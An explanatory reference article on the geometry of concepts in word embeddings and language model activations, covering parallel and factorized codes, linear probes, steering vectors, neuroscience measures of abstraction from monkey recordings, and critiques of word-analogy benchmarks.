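# Parallel and factorized concept geometry in word embeddings and language model activations

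## Concepts as offsets between vectors

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of usually tens or hundreds of numbers. Older language software treated each word as an entry in a vocabulary list, where the positions of "cat" and "dog" don't reflect their similarity. Embeddings are trained so that words used in similar contexts have nearby vectors. Country names form one cluster, and composers and universities form others, according to *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015). The training doesn't need labels for these categories. In the skip-gram method, for instance, the training procedure predicts the words around each word in a text and adjusts the vectors to reduce the errors.

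The offset between two word vectors also carries information about how the words are related. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) recalled a now well-known example: subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word is "queen". They tested the same arithmetic on pairs such as capitals and countries, singulars and plurals, and adjectives and superlatives. If the arithmetic works, the offset from "king" to "queen" is nearly the same as the offset from "man" to "woman".

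A concept is a property that can take different values, such as male or female. An offset is the difference between two vectors whose inputs differ in one concept. The context is everything else the input represents, such as whether it is royal. Offsets for one concept are parallel when they point the same way in different contexts. Cosine similarity measures how closely their directions match. It is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. Its value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, whatever their lengths, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

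### Activations, the residual stream and linear probes

An ordinary word embedding gives "bank" one vector, whether the bank lends money or borders a river. A language model starts from a similar table and then lets the context in. Nearly all current models are transformers, a network design that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the result as a residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two such additions. Its attention part brings in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward part then works on each token separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with h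 for the residual stream and ℓ for the number of the layer:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into a score for every possible next token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. In this reference, an activation is the vector the network computes for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

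The design favours directions over single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. But the design does not guarantee that concepts combine by addition. The residual stream sums the contributions of layers, and each contribution is a nonlinear function of what the layer reads, so it can depend on any combination of attributes. One has to measure whether "French" and "plural" contribute separate vectors to an activation.

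Offsets work much the same way in activations, except that the pair may now be two whole sentences, one true and one false, or one in English and one in French. The other basic tool is the linear probe. Researchers collect labeled activations and fit a weight vector w and a threshold, so that the dot product w·x of weights and activation is above the threshold for one label and below it for the other. The threshold defines a flat surface between the two classes, and w is perpendicular to it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives an example in which the log-odds that a model's output will be in French are a linear function of its representation of the input. An accurate probe shows that a linear map can extract the information, and later layers read the residual stream through linear maps, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

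### Two attributes and four points

The smallest case in which the context can matter has two attributes with two values each. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, explain it with a shape (circle or triangle) and a colour (red or blue), which make four stimuli and so four points in the space of activity. Let the attributes be s and c, each either +1 or −1, and let x(s,c) be the average activation for one combination. Then

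x(s,c) = m + s·a + c·b + sc·d

where m, a, b and d are vectors. The centre of the four points is m. The vector a belongs to s alone and b to c alone. The last one, d, is the interaction term: it enters with a plus sign when the two attributes agree and with a minus sign when they differ, so it depends on the combination and on neither attribute by itself.

Any four vectors fit the formula, because four points determine its four unknowns. If s is gender and c is royalty, d is a quarter of the difference (king − queen) − (man − woman), where that difference is the error in the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen".

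If d = 0, changing s from −1 to +1 adds 2a whatever the value of c, so the two s-offsets are identical and the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. This is a factorized code, the sum of one vector per attribute. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, and Fascianelli and colleagues draw the attributes at right angles to each other. That is a special case, since the definition here requires only that the vectors add.

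In a factorized code, a linear probe cannot compute whether the two attributes s and c differ, a function called exclusive or (XOR). The two points where s and c agree are opposite corners of the parallelogram, and so are the two where they differ. Both diagonals have the same midpoint, m. If a hyperplane separated the two pairs of points, m would have to lie on both sides of it, which is impossible.

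Now let d be different from zero and at right angles to a and b. The midpoints of the diagonals move apart, to m + d and m − d, and a probe whose weights point along d separates them. XOR has become readable. In exchange, the s-offset has come to depend on the context. It is 2(a + d) when c = +1 and 2(a − d) when c = −1. With a and d at right angles both offsets have the same length, and the cosine between them is

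(|a|² − |d|²) / (|a|² + |d|²)

where the bars denote length. Take |a| = |b| = 2 and |d| = 1, and the cosine is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees.

For example, suppose m is the origin, a = (2, 0, 0), b = (0, 2, 0) and d = (0, 0, 1). The four points are then (2, 2, 1), (−2, 2, −1), (2, −2, −1) and (−2, −2, 1). The signs of the three coordinates give s, c and their XOR, respectively. The s-offsets are (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2), which differ in the third coordinate but share the larger component, (4, 0, 0). The same three coordinates can therefore hold both a direction for s that works across contexts and a readable combination of s and c. A mixed code here means one with sizeable interaction terms, and it can still have reusable directions.

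How well the direction can be reused depends on the ratio of |d| to |a|. Suppose someone trains a probe for s only on the two points with c = +1, where the best weights point along a + d, and then tests it on the two points with c = −1. In the table, d gets longer while |a| stays at 2 and all three vectors stay at right angles.

| Length of d | Cosine between the two s-offsets | Distance between the XOR midpoints | Probe for s in the context it was not trained on |
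|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | correct |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | correct, with a smaller margin |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | no better than a coin toss |
| 3 | −0.38 | 6 | wrong on both points |

A probe trained on all four points together would read s along a in every row, so good accuracy on a mixed training set is weak evidence that the offsets are parallel. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of image models, separates three properties that are often all called linearity: a probe can tell the values of a concept apart, the concept has a consistent direction, and one fixed offset connects every pair. The second row of the table has the first property, partly has the second, and lacks the third.

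This argument depends partly on the right angles. If the interaction term d lies in the plane of a and b, it skews the parallelogram but leaves all four corners in that plane, and a linear probe cannot compute XOR unless d is comparable in length to a and b.

Real activations also scatter around their averages, because sentences with the same s and c differ in many other ways. A distance of 2 between the XOR midpoints is easy to detect if the scatter along d is 0.2 and nearly useless if it is 20. Four averages measured across thousands of coordinates will also practically never form an exact parallelogram, so d will practically never be exactly 0. We can instead ask how long d is compared with a and b, and with the scatter.

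A probe also needs larger weights to read a shorter interaction term. To recover the value +1 or −1 from a point, the weights for s need a length of 1/|a|, which is 0.5 in the example, and those for XOR need 1/|d|, which is 1. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found the same imbalance in a very small trained network that computes logical functions of its inputs. The largest weight was 4 for reading one input and about 13 for reading the XOR of two inputs. Since probe training usually penalizes large weights, a probe that could use either signal will tend to rely on the plain attribute. This may partly explain why probes often transfer to new contexts even when XORs are readable, although the evidence for this mechanism comes from a toy model.

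The number of interaction terms grows quickly with the number of attributes. Three binary attributes have eight combinations, three single-attribute vectors and four interaction terms, while ten attributes have ten single-attribute vectors and 1,013 interaction terms. A factorized code needs only the ten vectors and extends to unseen combinations. With all the interaction terms included, a linear readout could answer any yes-or-no question about the combinations, but the code would need many more dimensions and have noise in more of them.

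### Why it matters which code a model has

*The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) describes the neural codes in those two areas as "simultaneously abstract and high dimensional". The corresponding question for language models is whether a model has a direction for "plural" or "French" that works in nearly every context, while the same activations also contain terms that mark particular combinations of concepts.

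Whether a concept's offset stays the same across contexts determines how far to trust a probe outside the data it was trained on. It also affects which concepts to look for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda et al. (2023) on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes that classified them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent in a middle layer. A stone's colour is the XOR of whose stone it is and whose turn it is. A network that represents ownership and turn additively, with little interaction between them, would produce this pattern. Someone who had tried only colour probes would have concluded that the board was not linearly represented.

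The other practical use is steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs to try to bring about a behaviour. The vector is usually the average offset between examples with and without that behaviour. In a factorized code, adding 2a to a point with s = −1 gives exactly its partner with s = +1. But in the worked example with |d| = 1, adding 2a = (4, 0, 0) to (−2, 2, −1) gives (2, 2, −1), while the true partner is (2, 2, 1). The steered activation has the new value of s and the old value of XOR, a combination that no real input produces. An offset taken from one context and applied in the other gives an error twice as large.

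Experiments suggest that steering is less reliable when the offsets disagree in direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering increased the intended behaviour on average but pushed 29 to 43 per cent of test samples the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt used to produce the vector. The effect was larger and more reliable when the offsets in the training examples pointed in more similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also attributes the failures mainly to inconsistent direction and finds that the offsets are fairly uniform in length. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours, the size of the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict whether steering succeeded.

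These correlations across datasets do not establish the cause of the disagreement. Variation between sentences lowers the average cosine between offsets, just as an interaction term does. Distinguishing these two causes requires fixing the attributes in advance, averaging over many inputs for each combination, and testing the probe on combinations left out of its training data.

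## Three measures from neuroscience

Neuroscientists who study large groups of neurons work with much the same kind of data as language model researchers. They represent firing rates as a vector with one coordinate per neuron, then average the vectors from all trials of one experimental condition to get a point. The three standard measures for comparing these points came from work on a puzzling property of single neurons.

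### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and following rules, respond to several features of a task at once. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, argued that it is useful. Each neuron is one coordinate of the four-point formula, so neuron i has entries aᵢ, bᵢ and dᵢ in the vectors a, b and d.

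A neuron with pure selectivity responds only to s or only to c. A neuron that responds to both has linear mixed selectivity if dᵢ = 0. If dᵢ is not zero, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity and contributes to the interaction term.

A population of pure and linear mixed neurons is a factorized code, so its four points stay in a plane. Nonlinear mixed neurons can move the points out of that plane. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* summarizes the 2013 finding, from monkeys doing a memory task, that the population code has more dimensions when single neurons respond to nonlinear mixtures of conditions. The number of classifications a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

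If a monkey has learned that picture A goes with A′ and picture B with B′, distinguishing matching from mismatched pairs is an XOR problem. A downstream neuron can compute the XOR if one extra neuron responds differently to A′ and B′ only after A.

Random wiring can produce mixed selectivity without any learning, as in earlier models where each cell got fixed random inputs from the populations that represent the task variables. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) compared such models with recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two images. The random models explained only part of the selectivity in the recordings.

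Interaction terms can also make a variable's offsets less parallel, so Bernardi and colleagues asked whether the same neurons could support both many classifications and transfer to new contexts.

### A task with eight conditions

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. Of these, 629 were in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), which the researchers also count as prefrontal.

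On each trial, the monkey held down a button and saw one of four fractal images. For two of the images, the correct action was to release the button after the image disappeared, and for the other two it was to keep holding. Within each pair, a correct response to one image earned a drink, and a correct response to the other only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial, so action and reward were independent.

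After 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without warning. The correct action reversed for every image, and the reward changed for two of them. Each set of rules is a context, and in the trials that Bernardi and colleagues analyzed, nothing on the screen showed which context applied. The monkeys got the first image after a switch wrong, as expected. They then did better than chance on the other images the first time each appeared after the switch. This suggests that they treated the context as a whole instead of relearning each image.

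Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, each with its own combination of context, value (reward or no reward) and action. A balanced dichotomy splits the eight into two groups of four. There are 70 ways to choose four conditions out of eight, but choosing conditions 1 to 4 gives the same split as choosing 5 to 8, so there are 70/2 = 35 dichotomies. Four conditions give three dichotomies (s, c and their XOR), and sixteen give 6,435.

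Of the 35 dichotomies, three are context, value and action, four are the interactions among them, and the other 28 have no simple name. In a factorized code, the eight points are the corners of a box, possibly a skewed one, and a flat surface can separate only seven of the 35 dichotomies exactly. Three of the seven separate one face from the opposite face. The other four separate a corner and its three neighbours from the opposite corner and its three neighbours.

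### Computing the measures

The parallelism score (PS) uses only the average activity in each condition. For a given dichotomy, one pairs each condition on one side with a different condition on the other and computes each pair's offset. Eight conditions give four offsets, and the score for that pairing is the mean of the six cosines between them. Bernardi and colleagues did not assume they knew the right pairing, so they tried all 24 and kept the highest mean. For the context dichotomy, the natural choice is to match the same image in the two contexts, but matching conditions with the same value might align the offsets better.

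Taking a maximum raises the score even for meaningless data, so the null distribution has to be computed with that step too. Bernardi and colleagues randomly reassigned the condition labels across trials, separately for each neuron, and repeated the whole calculation 1,000 times. A PS counts as above chance if it is more than two standard deviations above the mean of the shuffled scores.

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear probe on conditions absent from its training data. Ordinary cross-validation holds out some trials but trains on examples of every condition. For CCGP, Bernardi and colleagues trained on three conditions from each side of a dichotomy and tested on the remaining one from each side. They averaged the accuracy over all 4 × 4 = 16 choices of held-out conditions.

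A shuffle is a weak null for CCGP because it removes nearly all information about the conditions. A better null is a code with plenty of information but no consistent directions. Bernardi and colleagues therefore moved the eight average points to random positions and rescaled them to keep the total variance between conditions. They kept the shape of the scatter around each point but shuffled it across neurons, independently for each condition. In this geometric random model, most dichotomies remain decodable, but CCGP is about 0.5.

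Shattering dimensionality is, despite its name, the mean accuracy of linear probes over all balanced dichotomies. Here the probes are trained on every condition and tested on new trials. Chance is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. A factorized code scores above chance. With eight conditions and no noise, it scores at least 0.6, because seven of the 35 balanced dichotomies are perfectly decodable and the rest are at chance or better.

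Testing for interaction terms requires an estimate of the shattering dimensionality that a factorized code would have under the same noise. Bernardi and colleagues simulated such a code by placing eight points at the corners of a box and adjusting the lengths of its sides until the simulated CCGP for context, value and action matched the measured values. They then computed the shattering dimensionality of 100 such data sets for each brain area.

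### The measures on four points

This example uses the four points from the worked example, (2, 2, 1), (−2, 2, −1), (2, −2, −1) and (−2, −2, 1), with independent noise of standard deviation 1 added to each coordinate. The cosine between the two s-offsets is 0.6, as before. The only other pairing matches points diagonally and gives the offsets (4, 4, 0) and (4, −4, 0), which have a cosine of 0. The PS for s is the larger of the two cosines, 0.6.

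A probe for s trained at c = +1 points along the offset (4, 0, 2), which has length √20 ≈ 4.47, and its boundary is halfway between the two points. Each point is 2.24 noise standard deviations from the boundary, so with normally distributed noise the probe classifies 98.7 per cent of samples correctly. At c = −1 the points are only 1.34 standard deviations from the same boundary, and accuracy falls to 91.0 per cent.

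The distance shrinks by exactly the cosine, 2.24 × 0.6 = 1.34. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, prove a general version of this. If L is the length of the offset in the new context, σ the scatter along the probe's direction and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

accuracy in the new context ≈ Φ(cosine × L / 2σ)

Their formula assumes that the probe's threshold moves to the midpoint of the new context's two averages. Here the threshold stays the same, because b is perpendicular to the probe's direction.

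A probe for s trained on all four conditions uses the first coordinate, where the points are 2 standard deviations from the boundary, and is correct 97.7 per cent of the time. A probe for c is equally accurate. A probe for the XOR can use only the third coordinate, where the points are 1 standard deviation from the boundary, and is correct 84.1 per cent of the time.

| Dichotomy | PS | Accuracy, trained on all four conditions | Accuracy at the value of c left out of training |
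|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.6 | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| XOR of s and c | −0.6 | 84.1% | 9.0% |

The dichotomy for c has the same scores as the one for s if we hold out a value of s instead. Shattering dimensionality is the mean of 97.7, 97.7 and 84.1, or about 93 per cent. Without the interaction term, a probe whose boundary passes through the centre would get the XOR right half the time, and the mean would be about 82 per cent.

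The probe scores 9 per cent on XOR because it learns s when c = +1, where the XOR labels are the same as the labels for s. When c = −1 the XOR labels reverse, so a probe that is right about s 91 per cent of the time is wrong about XOR 91 per cent of the time. Real recordings also produce scores below one half. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a classifier learned to tell left from right screen positions using the activity for a person's own position. It scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person had chosen to pursue, and 0.32 for the prey they had not chosen. Both scores were far from the shuffled ones, so the 0.32 means that the direction carried over with its sign reversed.

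### What the recordings showed

Bernardi and colleagues analyzed two 900-millisecond windows. The first ends just as an image appears, before the neurons can respond to it, so the value and action are those of the previous trial. The second begins once the neurons can respond, and the value and action are those of the current trial.

| Area | Shattering dimensionality, before → after | CCGP above chance, before | CCGP above chance, after |
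|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.70 → 0.88 | context, value | context, value, action |
| DLPFC | 0.75 → 0.89 | context, value, action | value, action |
| ACC | 0.74 → 0.88 | context, value, action | value, action, context at most weakly |

In every area and both periods, shattering dimensionality was more than ten standard deviations higher than in any of the simulated factorized codes. So the neural activity contained interaction terms, and it also had directions for several variables that worked across conditions. The PS agreed with CCGP in most cases. In the hippocampus, for instance, the previous action was decodable before the image appeared, but its PS and CCGP were both at chance.

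DLPFC is the clearest example of decoding without transfer. After the image appeared, a probe trained on all conditions decoded the context with an accuracy of about 0.9, while CCGP was at chance. In ACC before the image appeared, decoding was about as good and CCGP was about 0.8. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the decision causes the difference. The monkey has to combine context and image nonlinearly to choose an action, and this may add interaction terms that disrupt the context direction. They did not have enough neurons to test this in the short interval of the decision.

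CCGP for context also fell on trials where the monkey made a mistake, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in DLPFC and 0.065 in ACC. All three drops were significant. The accuracy of ordinary decoding did not fall significantly, but its average drops were 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, almost as large as those for CCGP in the two prefrontal areas, with standard deviations about three times as large. The data therefore support a connection between CCGP and correct responses, but they are weak evidence that the connection is specific to CCGP.

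To test the measures on a case where they knew which variables mattered, the researchers trained a small artificial network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. Eight digits also have 35 balanced dichotomies, and probes could decode all 35 from the last hidden layer, where shattering dimensionality was 0.96. Only parity and size had CCGP above the random model, and they also had the two highest parallelism scores.

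The monkeys were trained before the recordings, so the recordings can't show when the shared directions appeared. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed prefrontal neurons in monkeys throughout learning, using two sets of stimuli with the same structure of context, shape and XOR. Early on, there was no significant correlation between how neurons distinguished the contexts in one set and how they did so in the other (−0.15). By the end the correlation was 0.37, and a classifier trained to decode context in one set worked in the other.

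Courellis and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) recorded neurons in the human hippocampus while people inferred hidden changes of context. Zeng and Wang describe the behavioural test: after a single error, a person who infers the change should respond correctly to stimuli they have not yet seen in the new context, whereas someone who learns each stimulus separately would first repeat the old response. The researchers used the same three measures as Bernardi and colleagues. In *The shape of our thoughts*, their post about the study, they conclude that the hippocampus is important for quickly acquiring and using abstract knowledge. The study extends the monkey result to people and links the geometry to inference, though recordings alone can't show that the geometry produces the inference.

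Zeng and Wang describe the hippocampal code as low-dimensional, while Bernardi and colleagues describe the one they studied as high-dimensional. Both descriptions can be true because they rest on different measures. Bernardi and colleagues found that a code can have few large principal components (the directions along which the data vary most) and still have high shattering dimensionality.

### Where the measures can mislead

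The PS does not measure scatter. If the standard deviation of the noise in the worked example rises from 1 to 5, the true PS is still 0.6, but the accuracy of a probe for s falls to 66 per cent and that of the transferred probe to 61 per cent.

Noise also distorts the estimated PS when there are few examples, much more so in high-dimensional data. Suppose the four points sit in a space of 1,000 coordinates with noise of standard deviation 1 in each, and a researcher averages ten inputs per condition. Noise in the averages adds about 200 to the squared length of each offset, whose true value is 20. The noise adds nothing on average to the offsets' dot product of 12, so the expected cosine drops from 0.6 to about 12/220 ≈ 0.05. With 1,000 inputs per condition, it recovers to about 0.55. A low PS may therefore reflect too little data. But two random directions in 1,000 coordinates have a cosine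 that typically differs from zero by only about 0.03, so a PS of 0.1 can be highly significant even when the offsets are nearly at right angles.

Perfectly parallel offsets don't guarantee transfer either. Let a = (2, 0) and b = (2, 2), with no interaction term. The points at c = +1 are (4, 2) and (0, 2), and those at c = −1 are (0, −2) and (−4, −2). The PS is 1. A probe for s trained at c = +1 puts its boundary at a first coordinate of 2. Both points at c = −1 fall on the same side of that boundary, so the probe's accuracy there is 51 per cent. The probe has learned the right direction, but its threshold is wrong for c = −1. Bernardi and colleagues note that transfer can fail in this way when the directions for different variables are not at right angles.

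Shattering dimensionality is a poor measure of the size of the interaction terms. If d in the worked example is shortened to 0.1 and the noise along that coordinate is 0.02, the XOR can be decoded almost without error and shattering dimensionality is near its maximum. Yet the PS is 0.995, and the interaction accounts for only about 0.1 per cent of the variance between conditions. This code is mixed for some purposes, because a readout can use the combination, but it is factorized for the purpose of predicting how well a steering vector carries over to another context.

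All three measures also depend on which conditions the researcher includes, and CCGP depends on how many of them the probe trains on. If there are four conditions and the probe trains on one from each side, half of the possible splits use diagonally opposite points for training. In those splits s and c change together, so training can't separate their effects. Averaging over all four splits would lower the CCGP for s in the worked example from 0.91 to 0.71, and even a perfect square without noise would score only 0.75. Fascianelli and colleagues avoid this problem by training a shape probe only on red stimuli and testing it only on blue ones. Training on three conditions from each side, as Bernardi and colleagues did with eight conditions, also avoids it when the points form a rectangular box.

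An experiment can't reveal an interaction with an attribute that it doesn't vary. An offset for "plural" might be nearly constant across nouns but differ between English and French, and its PS would still be high if measured only on English sentences. CCGP tests a probe on conditions that were held out of its training, but the monkeys had seen all eight conditions many times. Bernardi and colleagues say that using CCGP as a proxy for generalization to truly novel situations is an assumption, which they consider reasonable when the new conditions resemble familiar ones.

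## How far word analogies are parallelograms

In 1973 the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people hold concepts as points in a mental space and relations as the differences between those points. They tried the idea on animal names. Multidimensional scaling, a method that turns similarity judgments into distances, gave each animal a position in a space of a few dimensions. To complete "rat is to pig as goat is to ...", one takes the step from rat to pig, makes the same step from goat, and picks the animal nearest the endpoint. If the fit is perfect, the four animals are the corners of a parallelogram. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, report that the model worked well for this small set of words but got little attention for decades.

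Mikolov, Yih and Zweig revived the parallelogram idea in 2013 with vectors from a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time. They trained the network on 320 million words of broadcast news and tested the vectors on 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "good is to best as smart is to ...". The best vectors got 39.6 per cent right without any training on analogies.

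### How the test works

The usual notation for a question is a : a* :: b : b*. For example, a and a* are "man" and "woman", b is "king", and b* is the hidden answer, "queen". In this section the letters stand for the vectors of these words, not for the attribute vectors of the four-point formula. The test has four steps:

1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Compute the point b + a* − a.
3. Compute the cosine between this point and every word in the vocabulary, leaving out a, a* and b.
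4. Answer with the word that has the highest cosine, and count the answer as correct only if it is exactly b*.

With a vocabulary of about 190,000 words, a random guess is almost never right. The larger set by Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, known as the Google set, has 19,544 questions on 14 relations and became the standard benchmark. *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) replicated the test and found that word2vec skip-gram vectors got 62.7 per cent of the questions right. Many researchers took scores like this as evidence that the offsets for a relation are nearly parallel.

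### Right answers without parallel offsets

Levy and Goldberg showed that, for vectors of length 1, the test is equivalent to searching for the word b* with the highest value of

cos(b*, b) − cos(b*, a) + cos(b*, a*)

The answer to "man is to woman as king is to ..." is therefore a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" and unlike "man". One large similarity can outweigh the other two terms. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to ...", word2vec gives Mosul, another Iraqi city, instead of Iraq. Mosul's cosine with Baghdad is 0.755 and Iraq's is 0.631, a difference of 0.124. Iraq is more similar to England and less similar to London than Mosul is, but these two advantages add up to only 0.034.

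They also tried using only the direction of the offset, choosing the word whose offset from b was most nearly parallel to a* − a. Accuracy on the Google set fell from 62.7 to 14.5 per cent. Many words lie in roughly the "female" direction from "king" without being royal. On another benchmark, where the task was to rank a short list of already related word pairs, direction alone did better than the standard method (44.8 against 38.5 per cent). So the offsets carry information about the relation, but a search through the whole vocabulary succeeds mainly because b* is close to the words in the question.

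*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) tested how often closeness alone can solve word analogies. One baseline ignores a and a* and returns the nearest neighbour of b. It was right 70 per cent of the time for plurals, because the nearest word to a singular noun is often its plural. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which gives b − (a* − a), still found the right plural 45 per cent of the time. Over all 14 relations, the standard method scored 0.60 and the nearest neighbour of b scored 0.24, so most of the accuracy depended on a and a*, but the share varied greatly between relations.

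The margin over the nearest-neighbour baseline also varied between embeddings. Linzen trained three embeddings that used different numbers of surrounding words as context. The one with the narrowest window, two words on either side, had the lowest accuracy (0.53) but beat the baseline by the widest margin (0.42). Ranking the embeddings by accuracy alone would therefore put the one with the best evidence for consistent offsets last.

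When Linzen allowed the question words as answers, the nearest word to b + a* − a was b in 93 per cent of cases and a* in another 5 per cent. He then reversed the questions, so that "Chicago is to Illinois" became "Illinois is to Chicago". Reversing a question does not change whether its four words form a parallelogram, but accuracy fell by 0.11 on average. It tended to fall most for relations where the nearest-neighbour baseline also lost accuracy (a correlation of 0.72).

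The Google set contains mostly easy relations. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) used a broader benchmark, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 98,000 questions built from 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Ten relations are inflections (student : students), ten are derivations, which form new words from old ones (home : homeless), ten are encyclopedic facts (Athens : Greece) and ten are lexicographic relations such as synonyms and part–whole pairs (sofa : couch, car : engine). The accuracy of GloVe, an embedding fitted to counts of how often words occur near each other, was 0.59 on inflections, 0.26 on encyclopedic relations and 0.08 on derivations. Accuracy was highest when the question words were close to each other and to the answer.

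Rogers and colleagues also found questions that the method cannot get right because it excludes the words in the question from its possible answers. For example, snow is to white as sugar is to white, but the method cannot answer "white". The same happens with animals that share a shelter and countries that share a language. A low score also does not show that the information is missing. They cite earlier work in which a supervised method recovered relations that the vector arithmetic missed.

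### Three parts of the analogy score

These criticisms leave open whether the offsets are parallel at all. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the flaws of the test from the properties of the embeddings. Write o_a for the offset a* − a and o_b for b* − b. Apart from the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

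The term b · b* is the within-pair similarity, for example how close "Paris" is to "France". The term o_a · o_b is the offset similarity, which the test is supposed to measure. The third term, o_a · b, does not contain b*, so it does not affect which candidate is chosen.

Each term was averaged for all 40 BATS relations, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Within-pair similarity was the largest. Offset similarity was always positive but almost always smaller than within-pair similarity.

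The same algebra explains why b scores highest when it is allowed as an answer. For vectors of length 1, b* scores higher than b only if o_a · o_b is greater than 1 − cos(b, b*). If the two offsets have the same length, the angle between them must be below 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). At exactly 60 degrees, b, b* and b + o_a form an equilateral triangle, so b + o_a is equally far from both words. The 60-degree threshold is the same however far apart the two words of a pair are.

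Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so adding one moves b a long way, but not toward any particular word. Rogers and colleagues had suggested instead that the singular and plural of a noun are so similar that their difference is nearly a zero vector, so adding it hardly moves b. The measurements fit Fournier and colleagues' account better. The mean cosine between two word2vec offsets for the same inflection is 0.295, an angle of about 73 degrees, which is well outside the 60-degree limit.

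Accuracy on inflections falls from 0.686 to 0.099 when the question words are allowed as answers. Inflections could still share a direction despite this drop. A cosine of 0.295 is far higher than unrelated vectors in 300 dimensions would have, but too low for the unrestricted test.

### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

Fournier and colleagues proposed two scores that measure the offsets directly. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the mean cosine between all pairs of offsets for one relation, which means averaging 1,225 cosines for 50 word pairs. It is a parallelism score in which the relation determines which words are paired.

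A positive OCS can arise without any link between the members of a pair. Suppose France is at (0, 1), China at (0, −1), Paris at (4, 1) and Beijing at (4, −1). The offsets from country to capital are both (4, 0), and their cosine is 1. If we pair France with Beijing and China with Paris, the offsets are (4, −2) and (4, 2), and their cosine is still 0.6. All offsets run from the cluster of countries to the cluster of capitals, so they point in broadly the same direction however we pair countries with capitals. An embedding that only separated countries from capitals would therefore have a high OCS.

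The pairing consistency score (PCS) corrects for this by comparing the true offsets with shuffled ones. Shuffling keeps the first word of each pair and rearranges the second words so that none ends up with its true partner. PCS is the probability that the cosine between two randomly chosen true offsets is higher than the cosine between two randomly chosen shuffled offsets (the area under the ROC curve), averaged over 50 shuffles. It is 1 if the true cosines are always higher and 0.5 if shuffling makes no difference.

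In the four-point formula, one attribute can be country or capital and the other France or China. If the vectors for the attributes and the interaction are at right angles, the true offsets are more parallel than the swapped ones exactly when the vector for France or China is longer than the interaction term. That vector represents what "France" and "Paris" have in common, and the interaction term represents what is peculiar to each combination. A longer country-to-capital vector raises both cosines but does not change which pairing is more parallel.

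For word2vec, the scores averaged over the ten relations of each type are:

| Type of relation | OCS | OCS with shuffled pairs | PCS | Accuracy, question words excluded | Accuracy, question words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 0.686 | 0.099 |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
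| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 0.063 | 0.006 |

Encyclopedic relations have a higher OCS than derivations but a much lower PCS. The shuffle only lowers their OCS from 0.198 to 0.170, so most of it comes from the clusters. Fournier and colleagues also built artificial relations from mismatched categories, such as the first words of one encyclopedic relation with the second words of another. These had an OCS of 0.260, higher than that of the real relations. Pairs of random words had an OCS of 0.000, and all the artificial relations had a PCS of about 0.5, as expected.

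Accuracy on encyclopedic relations does not fall when the question words are allowed as answers, probably because some of the right answers are question words. For example, the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white".

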